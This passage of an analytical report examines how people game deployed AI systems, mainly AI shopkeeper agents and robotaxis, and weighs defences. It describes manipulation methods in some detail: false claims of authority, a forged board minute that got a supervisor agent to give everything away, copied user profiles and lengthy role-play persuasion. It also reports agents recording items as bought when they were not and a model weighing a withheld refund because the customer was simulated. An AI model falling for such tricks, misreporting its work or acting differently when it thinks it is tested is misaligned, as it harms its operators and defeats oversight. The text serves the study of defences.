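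One employee's light-hearted request for a metal cube led to a run of orders for metal objects. Claudius quoted prices without checking what the objects cost, then bought a lot of cubes and priced them below what it had paid. That purchase caused the steepest fall in the shop's value.

Some of the AI's bad decisions had nothing to do with manipulation. It ignored an offer of $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, when six cans cost $15 online. It also charged $3 for a Coke Zero next to a staff fridge where the same drink was free. Anthropic did not publish a breakdown of the losses, so it is unclear how much came from manipulation and how much from poor judgement.

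Corrections didn't last either. One employee pointed out that a 25% staff discount made little sense when 99% of the customers were staff. Claudius announced a plan to abolish discount codes, but was offering them again within days.

### A Cybertruck for a dollar

Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven machines in the offices of AI companies and similar firms, with more than 500 users. One agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4, started a "happy hour" in which everything cost $1, including special orders, and quoted that price to a customer who asked for a Tesla Cybertruck.

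Another customer bought store credit, which the agent was selling at $1 for $50 of credit. He ordered 1,000 units:

1,000 × $50 = $50,000 of credit, for $1,000.

The agent then let him pay the $1,000 out of the new credit, so he had paid nothing and had almost $49,000 left to spend. After somebody asked whether it could afford the happy hour, the agent calculated that it had promised goods costing about $493,000 for $40 of revenue. It asked Andon Labs for guidance and eventually cancelled the orders.

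A single question about costs prompted the agent to check its figures. Andon Labs found more generally that reminding an agent of its profit goal could counteract the effect of constant exploitative requests. But customers had little reason to remind the agent, and it did not reliably remind itself.

### A supervisor that usually said yes

The second phase used newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. According to Anthropic's follow-up report, *Project Vend* (2025), Claudius could now always see what it had paid for its stock. It also had customer records, a web browser for comparing suppliers, and payment links that let it collect money before placing an order.

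The team also made Claudius follow procedures. Before answering a request for a new product, it had to check the price and delivery time with its research tools. Its prices generally rose and its delivery estimates grew longer, but both became more realistic.

A second agent, Seymour Cash, supervised Claudius as chief executive. It set sales targets, and Claudius needed its approval for financial decisions. After Seymour Cash was introduced, Claudius gave about 80% fewer discounts and half as many giveaways. By then the business had expanded to New York and London, and it largely stopped having loss-making weeks.

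The supervisor may not deserve the credit. It refused more than 100 of Claudius's requests to treat a customer leniently, but approved about eight times as many. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, both of which gave up the whole price.

Some invented numbers show why this matters. Suppose that a shop grants 50 discounts of $2 and 10 refunds of $10 each month, which costs it $200. If discounts then fall by 80% and refunds triple, the monthly cost becomes

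(10 × $2) + (30 × $10) = $320.

The shop could have been giving away more money than before, despite the large fall in discounts. Anthropic did not publish the amounts, so its figures don't show whether customers were getting less for free.

Anthropic concluded that the procedures were among the most effective changes. It found that the supervisor helped little and may have done harm, which it attributed to both agents running on the same model and sharing many of the same blind spots. If a shopkeeper wrongly grants 10% of requests and an independent supervisor wrongly approves 10% of those, only 1% of requests get through. If both make the same mistakes, close to 10% get through.

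Staff kept finding ways to mislead the agents. During a vote on the chief executive's name, an employee called Mihir suggested "Big Dawg". A colleague claimed, without evidence, that their whole part of the company had voted for it, and Claudius accepted the claim. The colleague then proposed changing the name to "Big Mihir", and Claudius announced that Mihir had been elected the actual chief executive. The people running the project had to reverse the appointment.

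### Three weeks in a newsroom

In mid-November 2025, Anthropic let journalists at the Wall Street Journal try to break both versions of the shop. Joanna Stern, who stocked the machine, described the trial in an article that the Greek newspaper To Vima republished. The machine was a cabinet attached to a fridge, with a touchscreen but no locks or sensors. It relied on customers' honesty and a security camera.

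The first version ran on Sonnet 3.7, the model from the first phase. It followed its rules while only a handful of people could message it, but became less strict after nearly 70 journalists joined the chat. Katherine Long, an investigations reporter, spent more than 140 messages persuading it that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962. It eventually declared a free-for-all that was supposed to last a day.

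Rob Barry, the paper's director of data journalism, then told Claudius that it was breaking a made-up company rule about disclosing someone's identity in the chat. He demanded that it stop charging for goods, and Claudius cut every price to zero. Around the same time, it approved buying a PlayStation 5, a live fish and bottles of wine, and gave them all away. By then it was more than $1,000 in the red, although the newsroom later returned the PlayStation.

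After a week, the second version took over, with Sonnet 4.5 and a supervisor called Seymour Cash. The supervisor ended the free promotion, and for a while Claudius refused requests for lower prices and special stock. Long then claimed in a PDF that the business was a public-benefit corporation whose mission included "fun, joy and excitement" for the paper's employees. She also forged the minutes of a board meeting, naming people in the chat as directors. According to the minutes, the board had suspended the supervisor's power to approve decisions and halted all selling for profit.

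Claudius passed this on to its supervisor, Seymour Cash. After the two agents discussed it, Seymour Cash accepted the board's decision and everything was free again. Claudius was supposed to need the supervisor's approval, but the supervisor relied on Claudius for news of the board and could not check it independently.

### Claims the agent couldn't check

Both tricks that made everything free relied on a claim of authority. Barry did work for the newspaper, but he had no right to set the shop's prices. The forged minutes described powers that nobody had granted to the people named in them. Customers' claims reached Claudius as text, just as its operator's instructions did, so it could judge only whether each message sounded plausible. Printed signs that redirect robots work in a similar way.

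A more direct impersonation worked at one of Andon Labs' other machines. The software showed the agent only each Slack user's display name, so two people with the same name looked identical. Some users copied the profile of an Andon Labs employee and persuaded the agent to agree to sell Apple MacBooks for $5 each. No order went out, because a person still had to make the final purchase.

Human shop assistants can fall for forged papers too, but they usually know their manager and can call to check. They may also lose their jobs if they give away the stock, which gives them a good reason to be suspicious.

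The agents' training probably made matters worse. Anthropic suspects that training Claude to be a helpful assistant made it too willing to agree to requests. Andon Labs makes the same complaint about all its agents, some of which gave discounts after being explicitly told not to. The explanation is plausible and fits the first phase, when Claudius refused dangerous requests but gave in on prices. It remains unproven because neither company tested it by comparing the agent with an otherwise identical model trained for business.

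Anthropic and Andon Labs offered another explanation for the newsroom failures. As the conversation filled Claudius's context window, the limited amount of text a model can take in at once, Claudius may have lost track of its original goals. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that ran the experiment, added that the model used had fewer safeguards than the versions sold to the public. Showing the forged minutes to a copy of the agent without the long history would help separate the effect of a crowded context window from gullibility.

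The number of customers also mattered because, as with age checks, more attempts make a success more likely, and a single success changes the price for everyone. If each message had an independent 1% chance of persuading the agent to make everything free, at least one of 140 messages would succeed about 75% of the time. With ten messages from each of 70 people, the figure would be 99.9%. An agent that copes with a handful of colleagues may therefore fail in a full newsroom.

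### Several possible causes of the improvement

The shop clearly did better in the second phase of Anthropic's experiment, but the experiment can't show that it became harder to game. Anthropic changed the model, tools, prompts and procedures, and there was no clear boundary between the phases. It added no new defences specifically against manipulation.

The attackers' behavior also changed. Anthropic admits its staff had begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals, partly because they had moved on to other tricks. Fewer requests for discounts would reduce the number granted even if the agent were as easy to persuade as before. Anthropic did not report the share of requests that succeeded, which would be more informative.

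The newsroom trial gives a better comparison because the same journalists attacked an older and a newer version within three weeks. Both ended up giving everything away. The older one did so after only a false claim in a chat message, and the newer one after a colleague supplied forged legal papers. This might mean the newer version was harder to fool, but Long also had more practice by then. Stern doesn't mention anyone trying Barry's claim on the newer version.

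None of these people were ordinary customers. Anthropic had invited the journalists to break the shop, and they risked nothing by trying. Andon Labs usually saw several attempts a day to trick each of its machines, and acknowledged that testing at AI companies may make the results less realistic. An agent in a railway station might face fewer attempts per customer, but it would meet far more customers, including some who want to steal rather than just amuse their colleagues.

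### Newer agents in 2026

In 2026 about 25 Fortune magazine staff tested a later agent, Vendo, by asking it to buy supplies for a conference. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* that Vendo refused to buy firearms, marijuana or edible insects. One editor used Claude to write a fake letter on hotel letterhead that named senior colleagues and told Vendo to treat a request as official, but Vendo rejected it.

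Vendo's refusal may not be a sign of progress, even though the forged letter resembles the forged board minutes. Lukas Petersson, Andon Labs' co-founder, responded that he was relieved that illegal goods were not so easy to get, so the letter may have been meant to support an illegal order. If it was, Vendo may have refused because of the goods rather than because it doubted the letter. Claudius had also turned down sensitive orders in the first phase. A forged letter asking for free snacks would have been a closer test. Lichtenberg does not name the model.

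Vendo had more trouble with the number of requests. It lost track of several orders, recorded items as bought when they weren't, and then ordered everything the night before the conference. A group of people could have disrupted it without a convincing forgery by sending many requests at once.

Andon Labs also runs a café in Stockholm through an AI agent. In the conference talk *Vending-Bench*, Petersson (2026) described how a customer simply asked for a 99% discount and the agent, running on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, agreed. Partly for this reason, the company later switched the café to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which it found much harder to manipulate. GPT-5.5 also refused to give anything free to an influencer who offered to promote the café to 17,000 followers, though Petersson thought the offer might have been a good deal.

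Gemini ran the café during the publicity around its opening and GPT-5.5 took over in quieter conditions, so the switch was not a controlled test. The earlier agent also made mistakes that customers did not cause. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes an account of it ordering 120 eggs for a café with no stove.

Andon Labs has since found a more careful way to make such comparisons. It copies a working agent, including its real history, and continues the copy's conversations in a simulation, so it can test several models on the same request. Petersson's team used this method to test a request to an AI-run radio station for a song closely associated with Nazi marches. In 25 trials per model, Grok 4.3 played the song more than 90% of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash about half the time, while Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 never played it.

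Twenty-five trials can't rule out an occasional lapse, and the song tests judgement about harmful content rather than resistance to false authority. But researchers could use the same method to test how older and newer models respond to the forged board minutes.

Ordinary simulations are weaker evidence about customers. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a benchmark in which an agent runs a simulated vending machine for a year and deals with problems such as hostile suppliers. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 made the most money in a three-way contest, with an average final balance of $11,182. A model that can profit from rival agents may still give in to a persuasive person. Agents may also behave differently once they recognize a test. Petersson described a model that considered withholding a refund because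 the customer was only simulated.

### Eighteen thousand cups of water

AI systems that take drive-through orders deal with customers who never agreed to take part in an experiment. The BBC's *Taco Bell rethinks AI drive-through after man orders 18,000 waters* (2025) reported that Taco Bell had introduced the technology at more than 500 US locations since 2023. In one widely viewed video, a customer ordered 18,000 cups of water.

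Accounts of what happened next differ. The BBC wrote that the order seemingly crashed the system. According to the AI Incident Database's public record of the case, *Incident 1274*, the system stalled and staff had to intervene. Restaurant Technology News' *How Taco Bell’s AI Drive-Thru Became a Viral Sensation* (2025) lists the order among pranks that the system processed, but BroBible's *Taco Bell Reconsidering A.I. In Drive-Thrus After Backlash And Viral Pranks* calls the attempt unsuccessful because an employee took over. None of them reports that anyone served the water.

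The customer made an absurd request in the expected form, as the people who booked 50 robotaxis to one street had done, and did not need to persuade the system of anything. A human cashier would have laughed or asked whether he was serious. The prank did the restaurant little harm beyond wasting staff time, but the video showed other people a trick that was easy to copy.

Dane Mathews, Taco Bell's chief digital and technology officer, told the Wall Street Journal that the system sometimes let him down and sometimes surprised him. The company advised its restaurants to monitor the system closely and to use it alongside human staff at busy times. It is unclear how many restaurants still take orders this way in 2026, or whether the software now rejects impossible quantities.

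United Nations University's *A Bold Leap into AI and a Quick Course Correction* uses the case to argue that companies should start with a few simple tasks and expand gradually. That would help with unusual requests in general, but taking a drink order is already a simple task, and the system still needed a sensible maximum order size.

### Limits, identities and approvals

The most reliable remedies are those that ordinary software or a person can enforce whatever a customer says, without relying on the agent's judgement. The table shows how three of them apply to the tricks described above. A person actually stepped in over the MacBooks and, by most accounts, the water. The other entries are inferences.

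| Trick | Fixed limits | Verified identity and permissions | Human approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacBooks for $5, through a copied profile | A minimum price would stop it | Would stop it | Stopped it |
| False compliance claim | A minimum price would stop it | Would stop it if customers can't change prices | Would help if it covers price changes |
| Forged board minutes | A minimum price would stop it | Would stop it if only the owner can change the rules | Would help if the person checks with the owner |
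| Many requests for small discounts | Only a limit on the total would stop it | Little effect | Little effect, since each request looks normal |
| 18,000 cups of water | A maximum quantity would stop it | No effect | Staff took over |

A limit on purchases is not enough. In the newsroom, Claudius started with $1,000 and could spend up to $80 per purchase by itself, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic's AI Lost Hundreds of Dollars Running a Vending Machine* (2025). Cutting every price to zero wasn't a purchase, so the limit didn't apply. A PlayStation 5 costs far more than $80, so either a person approved that purchase or the limit failed. The published accounts don't explain which.

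A better rule would cover everything the shop can give away. The checkout software could accept a sale only if

price ≥ cost, or the shortfall fits within today's allowance,

and count refunds, store credits and free items against the same allowance. With an allowance of $20 a day, persuasion could cost the shop at most $420 over three weeks. Leaving out refunds and credits would let customers ask for those instead, and both increased under Seymour Cash as discounts fell. The rule would also have to sit outside the agent's control, or a customer could talk the agent into changing it.

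Such limits matter more as agents handle more money. Ryan's *Will AI Store Managers Be Better Than Human Ones?* describes how Andon Labs gave an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 a corporate card and a $100,000 budget to open a shop in San Francisco.

Identity checks need to establish both who sent a message (authentication) and what that person may do (authorisation). Checking the unique account behind a display name would have exposed the copied profile. Barry would have passed authentication but failed authorisation, because the shop's owner had not allowed him to set prices. A list of permissions would also make forged documents less useful, since the agent could not act on a customer's PDF until the owner confirmed it through a separate account. But somebody has to keep the list up to date, and a stolen account would still pass both checks.

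Human reviewers catch cases that nobody thought to write a rule for. At Andon Labs, a reviewer stopped an agent from emailing the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to license algorithms after a customer pretended to have a $1 million budget. The company plans to keep people in charge of high-stakes actions until it trusts the models and its own controls.

The staff time needed for approvals depends on how many actions count as unusual. If an agent handles 2,000 requests a day, 2% of them need approval and each takes three minutes to check, a person spends two hours a day checking them. A stricter setting that flags 20% would need 20 hours of work a day, and the shop might do just as well to have employees serve customers directly.

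## Why early deployments are easy to game

Customers talked the AI shopkeeper into discounts during its first month, and Discord's age check accepted a video-game character on the day Britain's rules took effect. These cases suggest that AI systems are easiest to game when first released, but they don't show that the same tricks would fail later. Establishing that requires an argument and some evidence about older systems.

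| Case | What people exploit | Skill and motive | Cost to the attacker | Where it happened | Harm | What changed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxis | The rule to stop for people and obstacles; the booking service | No skill; protest, fun, harassment | A cone, or a $5 no-show fee | Public streets | Blocked traffic, trapped passengers | Slightly bolder driving; same rule about people close to the car |
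| Traffic signs | Camera perception | Machine learning; research | Computing and printing | Tests only, some on cars for sale | None known | No retest of any car |
| Lidar | Timing of laser echoes | Optics and electronics; research | About $2,300 of parts and $11,400 of instruments | Tests only | None known | Newer sensors resisted precise false objects; researchers then found a stronger flooding attack |
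| Person detectors | Camera perception | No skill for a box, machine learning for clothes; games, research, war | A box or a set of printed clothes | Tests; also tyres on Russian bombers, with unknown effect | None known | No retest of the robot; new clothes beat nine defences |
| Age checks | Age estimates and liveness checks | Little skill; access or privacy | A video game or a recording | Public use | Children may reach adult material | Game characters passed four of ten providers' checks about a year later |
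| Robots that read | Text in the camera image | Little skill for a note, more for a computed sign; research | Paper and ink | Tests only | None known | Larger models are often easier to redirect |
| AI sellers | Customers' messages and orders | No skill; fun, free goods | Time | Offices, a newsroom, drive-throughs | Over $1,000 lost in the newsroom | A newer version gave everything away after seeing forged papers |

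Members of the public have gamed robotaxis, age checks and drive-throughs in ordinary use without needing technical skill. Attacks that require expertise, such as lidar spoofing, come from researchers. This pattern may partly reflect what witnesses can notice, since they can see a traffic cone but not an infrared laser.

### Six premises

The argument that new systems are easier to game has six premises:

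1. Tests before launch include few people who want the system to fail.
2. After launch, the public tries far more things than the testers did.
3. Designers make the system cautious, and people can exploit caution that always takes the same form.
4. Every copy runs the same software, so a trick that works on one copy works on all of them.
5. Penalties and social norms are unsettled, so people risk little by trying.
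6. The operator has few past incidents to learn from.

Predictable caution and shared software help to explain why AI systems of any age are easy to game. A car that always yields is as predictable in its tenth year as in its first, and old fleets share software too. The claim that new systems are easier to game has to be based on testing, numbers, penalties and experience.

### Twenty testers and 100,000 strangers

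The robot that failed to detect eight Marines had been exposed for six days only to people who weren't trying to fool it. The designers of a talking robot in a cathedral did expect some trouble. *Observations of atypical users from a pilot deployment* (2025) describes how they consulted stakeholders and made the robot end a conversation if visitors kept straying from questions about the building. When it did this to one group, a member called it "a whore". The abuse surprised the designers because people usually behave respectfully in a church.

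Operators can recruit hostile testers, as Anthropic did when it invited journalists to break its shop. Numbers are harder to imitate. Suppose that each person who encounters a system has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a particular trick, independently of everyone else. The probability that at least one of n people finds it is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ.

If each person independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a trick, the chance that at least one of 20 testers finds it is about 0.2%. With 100,000 members of the public, that chance is about 99.995%, and on average ten people would find the trick. Professional testers are better at this than passers-by, but each of the 20 would need about a 39% chance of finding the trick for the group to match the public's 99.995%.

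The model fits obscure tricks better than obvious ones. If each person had a 1 in 10 chance of thinking of a trick, there would be an 88% chance that at least one of 20 testers would think of it. Stepping in front of a robotaxi and asking an AI shopkeeper for a discount are surely that obvious. Cruise's founder had videos of people jumping in front of cars by December 2022, so the company knew about the weakness while its service was still small. In such cases, the operator has probably accepted the weakness or has no good way to remove it.

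Extending the model shows when a system should become harder to game. Suppose a new product has 50 such tricks, 1,000 new people encounter it each day, and the operator fixes every trick 30 days after somebody finds it. On day 30, the public would know of about 48 tricks that still work. By day 60, that number would fall to about two.

That result depends on the operator being able to fix the weaknesses people find. If half of the tricks exploited behavior the product needs, such as a car yielding, those 25 would keep working for as long as the product stayed in service.

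### Caution and shared software

People were exploiting the caution of self-driving cars years ago. Gizmodo describes drivers who followed the cars closely and sometimes refused them the right of way at four-way stops. A passenger interviewed for *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026) said that a robotaxi "doesn't dare to compete for lanes" and that other drivers cut in front of it. Cutting in is closer to what Millard-Ball predicted than the pranks are, because these drivers just wanted to get ahead. But this is one passenger's impression, with no comparison to how often drivers cut in front of human-driven taxis.

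In the extreme case, pedestrians learn to claim priority every time and the vehicle makes no progress. Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, call this the Freezing Robot Problem. They tested a version of the game of chicken with a real automated vehicle and human participants, under conditions that limited the danger. The model fitted the participants' behaviour well, but only if it assigned a small penalty to a collision compared with lost time. Soni and Fox suggest that people were also trying to keep the vehicle out of their personal space. The small penalty may also reflect the safety measures, which gave participants less reason to fear being run over.

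San Francisco residents quoted in *Understanding and addressing the resistance towards autonomous vehicles (AVs)* (2023) complained that self-driving cars crept towards them on crossings or drove through while somebody was crossing. One person reported two near misses with Cruise cars on the same crossing. These complaints help explain the anger behind the protests and suggest that not everyone trusted the cars to stop.

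Robotaxis in a fleet share software, so someone who stops one can expect the same trick to work on the rest, while bluffing one taxi driver teaches a person little about the next. This advantage is much weaker across manufacturers. The two sign patterns that hid a stop sign from one commercial car failed on the others, although stepping out in front of the car worked on both Cruise and Tesla vehicles.

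Shared software also helps the operator, who can send one fix to every car, while a taxi company would have to retrain its drivers one at a time. It therefore favours the attacker only until a fix is ready, so again it matters how quickly the operator can produce one.

### Why people provoke robots

People treated robots this way long before robotaxis carried passengers. In 2015, two Japanese research teams presented studies of children who mistreated robots in shopping malls, and IEEE Spectrum's *Children Beating Up Robot Inspires New Escape Maneuver System* covered both.

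In a study published in full in 2016, Nomura, Uratani and colleagues investigated why children abused a robot in a mall hallway. Some children insulted the robot, repeatedly blocked its path and sometimes kicked or punched it. Over 13 days, the researchers approached children who had seriously abused the robot, including by touching it, and obtained 23 valid interviews with children aged five to nine. Most said they were curious about how the robot would react or enjoyed abusing it, and most considered it human-like. About half believed it could perceive what they were doing.

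These answers don't fit the idea that people mistreat robots only because they see them as objects. But the study has no comparison group of children who left the robot alone, so it can't show whether seeing a robot as human-like makes abuse more or less likely. Young children may also struggle to explain why they kicked something.

Brščić, Kidokoro and colleagues (2015) tried to protect a robot from such children by having it move to a safer place, such as a busier part of the mall. This reduced the number of abuse cases but interrupted the robot's work, according to *Expressing Anger with Robot for Tackling the Onset of Robot Abuse* (Nishiwaki, Brščić and Kanda, 2024). Polite or strongly worded requests to stop didn't seem to help much.

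Research reviewed by Nishiwaki and colleagues found that abuse escalates and becomes very hard to stop once several children take part. Something similar may happen with adults. Bystanders cheered on the man who attacked Doug Fulop's robotaxi, and the newsroom shopkeeper followed its rules until nearly 70 journalists joined the chat. To stop abuse before others join in, Nishiwaki's team tested whether a robot could discourage the first child by acting angry. In a laboratory experiment, children blocked the robot less often when it acted furious, but not when it showed quiet anger or scolded them. The short experiment may overstate the benefit, because a child who wants to see a reaction might also enjoy the fury after a few encounters.

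Adults mistreat robots too. In the field study *Too good to be true* (2024), which compared how people responded to gifts from robots and from humans, several people stole from the robot or touched it aggressively, but nobody did this to the humans. When the robot asked them to stop, some did, but others laughed and carried on, sometimes until the experimenter stepped in. The researchers couldn't tell which difference between the robot and a person led to the mistreatment.

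*Verbal Disinhibition towards Robots is Associated with General Antisociality* (2018) cites earlier studies in which abuse made up between 10% and more than 40% of what people said to artificial agents. The paper itself links such abuse to antisocial tendencies in general. If that is right, any large group of people will include some who are inclined to provoke a machine, whether or not the machine is new.

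Even if most people are friendly, an operator can't rely on everyone to be. The Canadian robot hitchBOT travelled thousands of miles with the help of strangers before somebody vandalised it. Anyone judging by its record up to then would have had reason to think the public was safe.

Motives matter to the argument that early deployments are easier to game because they change at different rates. Curiosity should fade once people have seen how a robot reacts, though people in each new city won't have seen this yet. Enjoyment may last longer, and anger over lost work could grow as a service succeeds. None of these studies followed the same public long enough to measure such changes.

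### Thirty egg attacks in Denver

Waymo's launch in Denver in September 2026 helps distinguish how long a product has existed from how long it has operated in one place. Stumpf's *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months* reports that the company's cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a driver by December. But by late November, Waymo had recorded about 30 incidents in which a man trapped its cars and threw eggs at them.

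According to the police description in Slashdot's *A Man In Denver Has Been Trapping Waymos* (2026), the man stopped his Toyota Corolla in front of a Waymo, took traffic cones from his boot and placed them around the Waymo so that it could not move. The eggs were vandalism, but the trap relied on the driving system, because a human driver could have moved the cones or driven over them.

The incidents also offer evidence about why cones stop these cars. Hackaday's *coning cars for fun and non profit* (2023) says that the cone used in the San Francisco protests stopped a car by blocking its sensors. Cuthbertson's *Man accused of ‘trapping’ Waymos and pelting them with eggs* says that the software treats a cone as a construction hazard it can't pass. Cones standing around a car wouldn't cover its sensors, so the Denver trap fits Cuthbertson's explanation better. It also fits the idea that cones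 work when they leave no gap. However, the Corolla blocked the way ahead, so the cones may not have trapped the car on their own.

Neither the Denver case nor the San Francisco case establishes whether trapping a robotaxi without damaging it is a crime. Denver's prosecutors declined to file charges and called the case a civil matter. Their spokesperson said they didn't believe there had been a crime "because there was no damage", although they continued to collect evidence. The 2025 charges against Quinn in San Francisco were all for vandalism, and CBS News' *Man charged with vandalizing multiple Waymo robotaxis in San Francisco* reports that three of the four concerned damage above $400.

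Even the cost in Denver is unclear. Cuthbertson gives cleaning costs of $800 to $2,000 per vehicle, which would total $24,000 to $60,000 for 30 incidents. Jalopnik's *A Ponytailed Man In Denver Threw Eggs At Waymos* puts the total so far at about $2,000. Which figure is right might affect whether a prosecutor or judge decides that the attacks caused serious harm.

Waymo had years of earlier incidents to learn from, so inexperience is a poor explanation for its part in this. People had vandalized its cars about 20 times in Arizona by the end of 2018, and Jalopnik says that Phoenix residents used similar tactics with eggs in 2021. Waymo gave the Denver police photographs and video of the suspect, but he was still able to trap its cars repeatedly. The service was new mainly to Denver's residents, police and prosecutors. If their familiarity with it matters more than the operator's experience,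 each new city may repeat some of the problems of the first.

The first few months without an attack can mislead a company with less history than Waymo. If a service completes n trips without an attack, a standard statistical rule puts the upper 95% confidence limit on its attack rate at about 3/n. After 10,000 such trips, the rate could still be about 3 in 10,000. Over 15 million trips, the number Waymo provided in 2025, that would mean about 4,500 attacks a year.

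### Old products with new abilities

A new system may be weak because it does something new, and how recently it was released may matter little. The two are hard to separate because new systems usually do new things. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from its conversations with the public, and within 16 hours of its release abusive users had it producing sexist and racist messages. People could corrupt it because it learned from whatever they wrote. An established chatbot would presumably have had the same problem after an update that let it learn this way.

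Several of the cases support this explanation. Robots could be misled by written instructions only once they had models that could read. Anthropic's shop developed a new weakness when it added a supervisor, Seymour Cash, with authority over prices, because a journalist could then forge a board decision taking that authority away.

If a product's age matters most, it should become steadily harder to game while it stays in service, but if new abilities matter most, it should become easier to game after each major upgrade, however old it is. In the model with 50 tricks, an upgrade that added 50 more would restart the count.

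### More cars and more reasons to stop them

A mature system can also suffer more attacks because more people encounter it. Waymo provided 100,000 trips a week in 2024 and an average of about 288,000 a week in 2025. If the share of trips with an attack had halved, the number of attacks would still have risen by 44%. SFist expected such incidents to multiply as Waymo prepared to launch in 20 cities in 2026.

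The motive to target robotaxis can also grow as a service expands, since a driver has little reason to fear a service with a handful of cars. The Denver man's Corolla belonged to a company that leases cars to drivers for Lyft, a ride-hailing service, and Jalopnik infers that he may have been losing business to robotaxis. This is only a guess, because nobody has identified him. SFist likewise suggests that robotaxis could become targets if many people lose their jobs to AI.

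A system that sells things can also become more rewarding to game even as it gets harder to fool, if it starts selling more expensive items. Suppose a trick against a new AI shopkeeper works half the time and yields a $20 item, for an average gain of $10 per attempt. If improvements cut the success rate to 10% but the shopkeeper now sells items worth $1,000, the average gain rises to $100.

A system is easier to game when each attempt is more likely to succeed, so growth of this kind doesn't contradict the claim that new systems are easier to game. But incident counts can't test that claim. Testing it would require operators to report both attempts and successes, and none of the companies in these cases has published both.

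### Funny failures

Reporting bias could make new systems look weaker than they are. People are more likely to share a video of a system accepting an order for 18,000 cups of water than one of it refusing. The same mistake probably also gets more attention when the technology is new. If the press reported 10% of 20 incidents with new systems and 1% of 100 incidents with old ones, readers would see two stories about new systems and one about old ones, even though the old systems had five times as many incidents.

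In the Denver case, Waymo recorded about 30 incidents but reported only seven to the police, so a researcher who counted police cases would miss about three-quarters of them. The case also shows that vandalism doesn't have to be new to get publicity, since a man with cones and cartons of eggs made national news years after Waymo's first vandalism reports.

Laboratory studies have a different bias. Researchers usually choose systems they can obtain and attacks they expect to work, and a failed attack is harder to publish. The study of four commercial cars was unusual in reporting mostly failed attacks. Much of the research on physical attacks therefore shows that a weakness can exist, but not how common it is.

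### The same trick on older and newer systems

Comparing older and newer versions avoids much of this bias, and the clearest example is lidar. Newer lidar sensors resist precise false objects better than older ones do. This supports the idea that later products are harder to game, although the sensors didn't improve because their makers had learned from attackers.

The newsroom trial is harder to interpret, because nobody is known to have tried the same trick on both versions of the shop.

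The evidence suggests that robotaxis have a weakness that experience has not removed. In July 2026, six months after the attack on Fulop's car, *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) reported another act of vandalism that had left a Waymo passenger helpless and in danger. *Trapped! Inside a self-driving car during an anti-robot attack* (Griffith) also mentions a man who tried to cover the sensors of a stopped robotaxi with passengers inside in 2024. The false bookings can't be compared over time in this way, because nobody appears to have repeated that prank.

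The evidence on age checks allows only a partial before-and-after comparison, because the later study of ten providers does not appear to have included either of the vendors whose checks people fooled with a game character in 2025. The studies of robots that read text compared models with different abilities, not one product before and after a repair.

The other cases have no before-and-after evidence because nobody has published a second test of the car that missed altered stop signs or the robot that missed the Marines.

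## Defences for operators, manufacturers and regulators

Operators can't wait for retests like these before choosing their defences. They have the most freedom before release, when they can still change the design, shrink the launch or cancel it.

### Hostile tests and small launches

In a hostile test, people try to make a system fail. The most useful testers are outsiders who know how its defences work. The newsroom trial of Anthropic's shop and the experiments with printed clothing clearly show that such tests find weaknesses. There is less evidence that products become harder to game afterwards, because companies rarely publish results from a second round of testing.

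California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted rules for driverless cars in April 2026 that rely heavily on mileage. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company must drive ordinary-sized cars for 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before it applies to deploy them. Those miles are a poor test of how the cars respond to people who try to game them. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that the company's fleet covers more than four million miles and 400,000 rides a week, or roughly ten miles per ride. If one ride in 100,000 involved an attack, there would be about one attack per million miles, and a 50,000-mile phase would have only about a 5% chance of including one.

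California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* requires companies to submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the car poses no unreasonable risk. The safety case must address AI safety and cybersecurity, and explain how the company tests its plans for responding to incidents. The definition doesn't mention people who deliberately deceive or obstruct the car. But the DMV can ask for more information and consult outside experts, so it could use the safety case to demand tests of this behaviour without a new law.

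Such tests should include the staff and services that the car relies on. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm the choice. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many asked for confirmation at once that replies came late and some cars held up traffic.

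Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), he argued that regulators should require proof that robotaxis can cope with an earthquake. The blackout exposed a problem that a test of one car would not have revealed. Nobody attacked the fleet, but the blackout is the best available evidence of what would happen if somebody confused many cars at the same time.

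A small launch limits the harm an unknown weakness can do. Until 2026 the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit, so in 2023 it had to negotiate a voluntary cut in Cruise's fleet. It can now restrict a fleet's size, area, hours or speed, or require a person on board. An operator can similarly limit how much an AI shopkeeper spends and gives away.

One drawback of a small launch is that tricks take longer to come to light. If one person in 10,000 would discover a trick, a service that meets 1,000 new people a day will take about ten days on average to expose it, and one that meets 100 a day will take about 100 days. Another drawback is that settings chosen for a small fleet may stay in use after the fleet has grown. Waymo says it introduced its confirmation requests out of caution during early deployment and had to revise them after the blackout to suit its current scale.

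### When stopping is what the attacker wants

A driverless car's usual fallback is called a minimal risk condition, which California defines as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip can't or shouldn't continue. Stopping makes sense when the system's uncertainty arises by accident, but it also lets someone stop the car by causing that uncertainty deliberately.

Some invented costs show why operators keep the rule anyway. Let an unnecessary stop cost 1 and a crash cost 1,000, and let q be the chance that the car's doubt reflects a real danger. Stopping is the better choice if

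1,000 × q > 1,

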